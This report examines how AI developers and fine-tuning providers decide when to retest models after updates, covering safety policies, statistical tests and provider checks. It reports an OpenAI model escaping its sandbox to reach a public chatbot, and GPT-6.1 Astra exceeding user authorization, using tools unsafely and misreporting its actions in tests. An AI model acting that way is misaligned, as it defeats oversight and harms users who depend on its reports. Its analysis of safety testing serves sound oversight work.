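Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer whose safety case depends on them should retest them after each update. If the developer also relies on monitoring the model's written reasoning, that monitoring needs a similar check, because an update can make the reasoning less transparent.

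### Anthropic's move from fixed triggers to regular reports

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated.

The interval had been three months. Anthropic extended it because frequent deadlines had led staff to prioritize running evaluations over being thorough and improving their methods. Anthropic finished its last round under the old rule three days late, and the delay gave staff time to refine how they drew out the model's abilities. Testing too often can make the tests worse, at least when the same few experts run and improve them.

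Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, no longer sets a compute trigger. Section 3.1 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and Anthropic says these reports will not accompany each new model. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping.

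A version released just after the coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months. The policy shortens this wait for large changes. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has to publish the analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. System cards, which Anthropic publishes with new models, can fill some of the remaining gap.

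These deadlines apply to publishing an analysis, and the company can test more often than it publishes. But outsiders can no longer use a number to work out when a comprehensive assessment is due.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability." The rule for incremental updates is somewhat circular, because a developer has to test an update to learn that its abilities have increased unexpectedly. A cheap test of every update would solve this problem, but the framework requires the full set of automated tests only for models it covers.

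A footnote covers models that OpenAI has fine-tuned, compressed, or trained to imitate a larger one. If the original was below the High level, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is sensible because, although fine-tuning can weaken refusals, that matters less for catastrophic risk if the model lacks the dangerous ability. The same reasoning would not work for a model above the High level, whose safety depends on its safeguards, and the footnote doesn't cover such models.

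Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds it first set out in 2023. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on compute thresholds set in law.

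OpenAI's post of November 18, 2026, describes three stages. In the research stage, models train and work in isolated environments. Employees then use them for practical tasks, and finally the public gets access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the required evidence now includes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. As access widens, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's own conduct.

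The early stages matter because a capable model can cause trouble well before a review for public release. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reported that monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

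### Google DeepMind and the European Union

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements that developers' policies share. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called these tests early warning evaluations because they were meant to give warning before a model reached a critical level. Like Anthropic's old policy, this rule combined a measure of training with a time limit, so a long series of small updates would eventually trigger a test.

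The European Union has a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of testing. At one level, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. These triggers can be based on elapsed time, training compute, a new stage of development, wider user access, more computation during use, or new tools.

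The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's detailed standards for model evaluations. The developer broadens its assessment or carries out a full one depending on the test results and on incidents and monitoring after release. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the serious risks, analyzes each and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Developers must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, but can reuse any earlier analysis that still applies.

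They must also repeat the process when they have good reason to think their original case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has changed what the model can do. They must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

The code leaves the choice of triggers to the developer, which has to describe and justify them in its safety framework. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's confirmation. This lets someone outside the company question a poor choice, though it doesn't prevent the developer from making one.

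| Policy | When a new assessment is due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, or sooner for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | When a deployment could plausibly reach a danger level that current safeguards don't cover |
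| OpenAI, November 2026 | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| EU Code, lighter tests | At trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies |
| EU Code, full assessment | Before market release, when the safety case weakens, and regularly for the most capable models |

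### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU code also makes exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process, and many incremental updates could qualify. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that such a model can skip independent external evaluation, and that the comparison depends partly on benchmark results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report.

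The exception depends on a reliable comparison between the two versions. Suppose the old version answers 60% of dangerous questions correctly and the new one 65%. If each version answers a separate set of 200 questions, a test at the 5% level will detect the difference only about one time in six. A developer could run this small test, find no significant difference and wrongly describe the models as similar.

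In a better test, the developer decides in advance how large an increase in the failure rate would matter, say 5 percentage points, and claims similarity only if the results rule out an increase that large. The earlier formula for comparing two failure rates then gives the number of questions needed, with 0.05 in place of the difference between the rates. Here z₁ is 1.645 because only an increase matters.

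If both versions have a true accuracy of 60%, a test needs about 1,200 questions per version to have an 80% chance of showing that they are similar. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions in pairs would reduce that number. At 30 cents each, 1,200 answers cost $360, so cost doesn't justify using the weaker test, although writing 1,200 good questions about biological weapons is more difficult.

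Even a large test covers only the dangers included in its questions. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers could differ widely on individual behaviors. Developers should therefore show separately for each catastrophic risk that an updated model is similar to the one already tested.

### A proposal for tiers of testing

The EU's rules for the most advanced models raise the question of which models need expensive safety tests. Vanschoren (2025) proposes reserving these tests for models that pass a set capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. The proposal comes from *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's research center, and is not the Commission's position.

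The study combines capability tests with safety benchmarks because a model's general ability doesn't always indicate how dangerous it is. A model that is mediocre on general benchmarks may still be unusually willing or able to help with a cyberattack, and a developer who used only general ability to decide which models to test further would miss it. The developer would also miss an update that barely changes a model's average scores but improves one dangerous skill.

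Cheap tests are better in some fields than others. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature, while tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Vanschoren also warns that model-written tests can be unreliable and that fixed benchmarks may miss complex, unforeseen harms, and so keeps a role for expert red-teaming. A developer who follows this approach should send updates to experts more readily in the fields where its cheap tests are weakest.

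### Reduced testing in practice

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, shows how the old triggers worked. Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4 less than three months earlier. It explained in an addendum to the Opus 4 system card that Opus 4.1 had reached neither the fourfold increase nor the six-month limit, so the policy didn't require a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic still ran automated tests to track the model's progress and check its own assumptions. This is close to the procedure of running less demanding proxy tests first, with the earlier full assessment as the baseline.

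OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. If stronger models from the same company are already in use, a weaker one is less likely to create a new catastrophic risk. But this argument covers only ability. Users don't learn whether the new model is more deceptive or refuses less, and outsiders have no published results to check the company's judgment against.

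Both decisions relied on the release being a modest step. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that testing a modest update can still uncover a reason not to release it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and to use it in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The new version was supposed to handle harder tasks with less supervision. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

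GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded what users had authorized and was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint also reported that the model used external tools when this was unsafe.

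The faults may be related to the greater persistence that OpenAI wanted. Jain described a trade-off in which an agent that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle finishes more tasks but sometimes uses methods the user hasn't approved. A test that measured only completed tasks would have shown only the improvement.

Testing whether the model lacked dangerous capabilities would have helped little here, because the previous version had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety argument therefore had to rest partly on the model's behavior. The company's framework lists reliable instruction-following as one claim that can substitute for inability. The tests showed that this claim was weaker for the new model, which was probably at least as capable of causing damage as the previous version.

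The case is good evidence that tests of an incremental version can stop its release even at a commercially awkward time, since the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. The case is weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, because the press accounts don't include failure rates, the number of tasks or the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether the tests would have caught a milder version of the same fault.

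### Letting developers judge their own updates

Many of these rules depend on words such as "significant" and "plausible", and the company that wants to release the model usually decides what they mean. A more careful judgment is more likely to delay a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

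Slow drift is a problem here too. Anthropic compares a new model with models whose risks it has already analyzed. If the last analysis were several versions old, this comparison would reveal a series of small gains. But an analysis in a system card also counts, so if every version came with a brief one, each new version might be compared only with a slightly weaker predecessor, and none would seem significantly more capable.

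Developers have a good argument against relying on compute alone. OpenAI points out that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in compute might miss such a change, or a new tool that makes the same weights more dangerous. Developers can use judgment to account for both, and to avoid having experts reassess a model whose extra training only made its tone more pleasant.

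Outside scrutiny can make that judgment more trustworthy, but the current arrangements are limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't judge the substance of its decisions. Its policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers models that could automate AI research and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, asks for one. Anthropic says it is working toward making such reviews a regular practice.

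Fixed triggers and judgment work better together. A developer could require a full assessment after a set amount of compute or time, and let its staff order one earlier but never delay it. It could also compare every update with the last fully assessed version. The developer would sometimes pay for an unnecessary assessment, but it could no longer postpone one indefinitely by calling each change minor.

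### Less attention to everyday harms

Retesting catastrophic-risk claims first can leave less time for failures that affect many more people. OpenAI's framework excludes harms below its severe level, and the company handles persuasion through other policies. A rule that required tests only for catastrophic risks would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The EU code is broader and always requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

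Frequent small harms can also outweigh a rare disaster in the cost calculation. Suppose an update causes one additional failure per 100,000 conversations on a service that handles a million a day, or 3,650 additional failures a year. If each did $10,000 of harm, the total would be $36.5 million, more than the $20 million that the hypothetical catastrophe added to the average cost of a missed regression.

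Proxy tests are the cheap part of catastrophic-risk testing, and they take little money from other tests. At $1,300 per version, they cost about a quarter as much as the $5,000 sweep, so a developer who can afford the sweep can usually run both. Expert time is scarcer than money. A clinician who reviews answers about self-harm can't stand in for a virologist, but both may depend on the same few engineers to build and maintain their tests.

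If only tests for catastrophic risks can stop a release, commercial pressure will tend to override bad results on other tests, as happened when OpenAI gave more weight to good user ratings than to its testers' unease about GPT-4o. Unauthorized actions and false reports of completed work are everyday problems for people who use agents, and they were enough to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from public release.

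## How fine-tuning providers check customers' models

OpenAI could assign its own staff to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit to release. A company that sells fine-tuning faces a similar decision for every customer's model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its own model on them and runs the result on its computers. The Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models.

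Fine-tuning jobs can be very small. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The guide's sample job finished in about 15 minutes, and customers are unlikely to accept a week of red-teaming after such a short training run.

The provider also knows little about what the model is for, and the same answer can be right for one customer and wrong for another. HKU SPACE's *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova*, a repost of an article by Amazon's cloud division, describes versions of Amazon's Nova model trained to recognize abusive text. The training data for such a model contains the hate and threats that a safety filter is designed to detect.

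### What the providers check

Microsoft gives the most detailed description. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, its Azure service checks each job twice.

1. Before training, it screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and a message names the kinds of harm.
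2. After training, it simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of harm in the answers. If they appear at more than an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the model.

Microsoft doesn't charge for training that fails either check. Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable, and customers can't change the thresholds, even if they set up their own content filters. Microsoft publishes neither the acceptable rate nor the number of test prompts, so a customer can't work out how large a regression the test would detect. The page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, although Microsoft (2026) has since expanded training for the reasoning model o4-mini.

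OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, propaganda, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail. Customers can see which categories failed, which helps them fix the training data. OpenAI doesn't disclose the thresholds or the number of examples. Its guide doesn't specify whether the test covers the checkpoints saved from the last three passes through the data, which customers can also use.

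OpenAI also screens training files. A customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, quotes a message rejecting a file with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies".

Amazon Web Services (AWS) discloses less. On its Bedrock service, customers can fine-tune Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs that "automated tests" have flagged as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms. AWS advises customers to check their data against Anthropic's usage policies and contact support if the problem persists. The guide gives no categories or thresholds and describes no test of the finished model.

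The published categories all concern harmful content. Neither Microsoft's list nor OpenAI's includes sycophancy, invented facts, broken output formats or unauthorized actions by an agent. A customer's model could get worse in any of these ways and still pass the checks.

### What a pass threshold can detect

Unlike the baseline comparisons that developers use, a threshold doesn't measure how much a model's failure rate has changed. Suppose a provider tests 13 categories with 100 prompts each and blocks any model with more than five failures in a category. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.) If a customer's training raises the failure rate in one category twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, the model still has a 98% chance of passing that category.

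The same test would also block many tolerable models. A model that fails 2% of the time in all 13 categories has an 18% chance of exceeding the limit in at least one. If the provider allows eight failures instead of five, that chance drops to about 0.2%. But a model that fails 10% of the time in one category then has a 32% chance of passing that category's test, up from 6%. A provider with thousands of customers has a commercial reason to prefer the looser limit.

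One advantage of a fixed threshold is that it stays the same however many times a customer fine-tunes a model. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so the model could drift slowly over several rounds.

Providers could easily report failure rates by topic and compare them with the original model's. They own the original model, so they can run the test prompts on it once and use the results as a baseline for every customer. Telling customers that their model's failures on self-harm had risen from 0 to 4 in 100 would be far more useful than telling them that it had passed. Once the baseline exists, this would need no additional model calls.

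Customers who receive a verdict without scores also can't tell whether a changed verdict reflects a change in their model or in the test. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini reports that a dataset that once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same random seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models that it accepted for GPT-3.5, although its public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file. Both complaints are unverified, and they don't show how common the problem is.

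### The cost per job

A test costs the same whether the customer trained on 50 examples or 50,000, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a small job. According to the article that HKU SPACE reposted, one hour of training Nova on 10,000 examples costs about $55. The table compares that price with the cost of several tests. The first row assumes short answers and a cheap automated grader, at one cent per response. The next two rows use the earlier assumption of 30 cents per response.

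| Test | Cost | Compared with a $55 job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 responses at 1 cent each | $13 | About a quarter |
| 1,300 responses at 30 cents each | $390 | 7 times |
| A sweep of about 16,500 responses | $5,000 | 90 times |
| The full re-evaluation in the earlier cost example | $400,000 | 7,300 times |

At the same price per example, a job with 50 examples would cost about 28 cents, and even the $13 test would cost nearly 50 times as much. Providers also run more tests when one job produces several usable models. On Azure, for example, a customer who pauses a job gets a checkpoint, and Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on it before the customer can deploy it.

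Fees for training therefore can't pay for much testing, but fees for use might. If "trillions" of tokens means at least two trillion and "hundreds" of customers means at most 999, the average is at least about 2 billion tokens per customer. At that minimum and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the average customer would pay about $2,000, enough for the $390 test but not for the $5,000 sweep. But a few large customers probably account for most of the traffic, and many fine-tuned models may hardly be used.

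Whether a test is worth its price also depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose one customer model in 100 has a serious regression, and the $390 test finds half of them. The test pays for itself if a missed regression does more than $78,000 of harm:

390 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 78,000

If the $5,000 sweep finds 70%, the additional $4,610 is worth spending only when a miss costs more than about $2.3 million. Few small customers could do that much damage with an internal tool, but a customer with a million users could. It would make sense for a provider to run the cheap test on every model and the sweep only on models with traffic above a certain level, because both the harm and the revenue to pay for testing grow with use.

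### Whether a small test predicts the wider result

Domingues and colleagues found that a short set of questions can show that a model has changed a lot, but not which behaviors changed. Separate thresholds for 13 categories are better than one overall rate, but they help only with behaviors in those categories. For example, a test for hateful text might miss a rise in discrimination, because a model can treat job applicants unfairly without writing anything hateful.

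That study mostly used harmful training data. Most customers presumably upload harmless data, and the earlier results on harmless data conflict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that trivial changes to the training setup could noticeably alter safety scores. A provider therefore shouldn't apply one job's test result to the next, even when the customer trains on the same data again.

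Screening the data predicts a model's behavior even less reliably than testing the model does. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university research institute, warned that data can weaken a model's safeguards even if moderation tools don't flag it. A customer can choose such data deliberately to get a less restrained model, or use it by accident. In both cases, testing the finished model matters more than screening the data, and the test has to cover requests unlike those in the customer's data.

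### Monitoring in use

Providers can also monitor how customers use their models. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI runs such checks on its models in use, including fine-tuned ones. It can block individual end users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it can revoke an organization's access after repeated violations.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS detects violations automatically and may ask customers to explain their use. AWS can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer. It keeps all traffic with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers. It keeps flagged traffic with most OpenAI models for the same period. None of these models is on AWS's list of models that customers can fine-tune. For Nova, AWS's *Responsible use* says that Bedrock doesn't store or review prompts or responses.

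This protects customers' privacy, but it prevents AWS from replaying a Nova customer's old conversations through a new version. Customers can do this themselves, because Bedrock lets them save their own prompts and responses. A hospital that had saved 10,000 real questions could replay them after each round of fine-tuning, which would be a far more relevant test than any the provider could design.

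Monitoring is also designed to detect abuse, so it can miss regressions, which often involve none. If a fine-tuned model starts giving patients the wrong dose of a common drug, the conversation contains no forbidden request and probably no forbidden content. The customer's own staff are most likely to notice the error.

### Who has to test again

According to their documents, the providers leave most of the checking to customers. AWS tells customers they are responsible for the content they generate with Bedrock, though its Nova pages describe safety as a responsibility shared with customers. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations even after a model has passed all 13 categories.

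This division is reasonable for tests of the customer's own task, because the customer knows what a good answer looks like. It is less reasonable for tests of general safety. A small company that fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions has no reason to expect the model to refuse requests for malware less reliably. It may also have nobody who could test for this, while the provider has the prompts and the expertise.

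Customers can't rely on the original model's test results alone either. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), AWS's public description of that model's testing and limits, warns that not all of its content applies to customized versions. It also says that the model supports more than 200 languages but that its guardrails are intended for only 15, which don't include Greek or Polish. A company that fine-tunes Nova for Greek customers therefore has to run its own safety checks in Greek.

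AWS lets customers with an approved business need adjust Amazon Nova's settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed (*Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). A customer who changes these settings and fine-tunes the model at the same time should test each change separately to find out which one caused any rise in harmful answers.

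Providers sometimes supply testing tools. Microsoft offers customers a service in which one GPT-4o model attacks their application and another rates the answers on a four-level risk scale. The application may itself run on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and such closely related models could share blind spots. Checking some of the ratings by hand would show whether the rating model is missing anything obvious.

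OpenAI's customers who use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will soon have to replace them, which is a larger change than another round of fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. On January 14, 2027, it will shut down both models and every fine-tuned version of them. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but OpenAI's *Model optimization* doesn't list that model as open to fine-tuning.

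A customer who moves to Luna will therefore replace a model trained for the task with a newer one that relies on prompts alone. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on both models before switching. Customers should do this before January 14 and save the responses, because afterwards they can run the old model only if OpenAI provides dedicated capacity for it, which it may do in some cases. OpenAI's evaluation tools will not be available for the comparison after November 30, 2026, when the company retires them. It is directing users to another product, Promptfoo.

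### The European Union's compute threshold

A customer can also become legally responsible for a modified model. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 give a rough test for this. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't learn or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

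Hardly any fine-tuning job uses close to a third of the original model's training computation. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the customer would have to train on more than 5 trillion to exceed a third. A job with 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 5 million tokens per pass, a millionth of that amount.

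Because the computation threshold is high, these rules in most cases don't require the customer to re-evaluate the model as a new provider would. Other parts of the AI Act can still apply, such as the rules for high-risk uses like hiring. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies from duties meant for model developers. But computation is a poor measure of how much an update has changed a model's safety. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals with a single pass through ordinary public datasets, using far less computation than any such threshold.

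### When the weights are open

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them on their own computers. No company screens the data, tests the result, blocks a failing model or monitors its use. The original developer may never learn that the new version exists. Some customers still choose to go through a provider, as when they fine-tune Llama on Bedrock.

A 2024 report from the AI policy nonprofit Partnership on AI divides the work on open models among several groups, including companies that adapt them, companies that build applications on them, and outside evaluators such as METR. Each group can assume that another has done the testing. If one company fine-tunes a model for medicine and a second merges it with a coding model, the second company needs to test the result, even if both original models passed their tests.

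The original developer can still supply safeguards. Meta released Llama 3.1 with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters the main model's inputs and outputs, and with a default safety configuration that developers can change. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter's weights, so the filter can still catch harmful answers after the main model has become less likely to refuse. But whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

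Open weights make testing easier. A company with its own copy of a model can keep the old version indefinitely, rerun it on new prompts and be sure nobody has replaced it. It can also use Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare failures. A careful company may therefore know more about its own fine-tuned Llama than it could learn about a model it rents.
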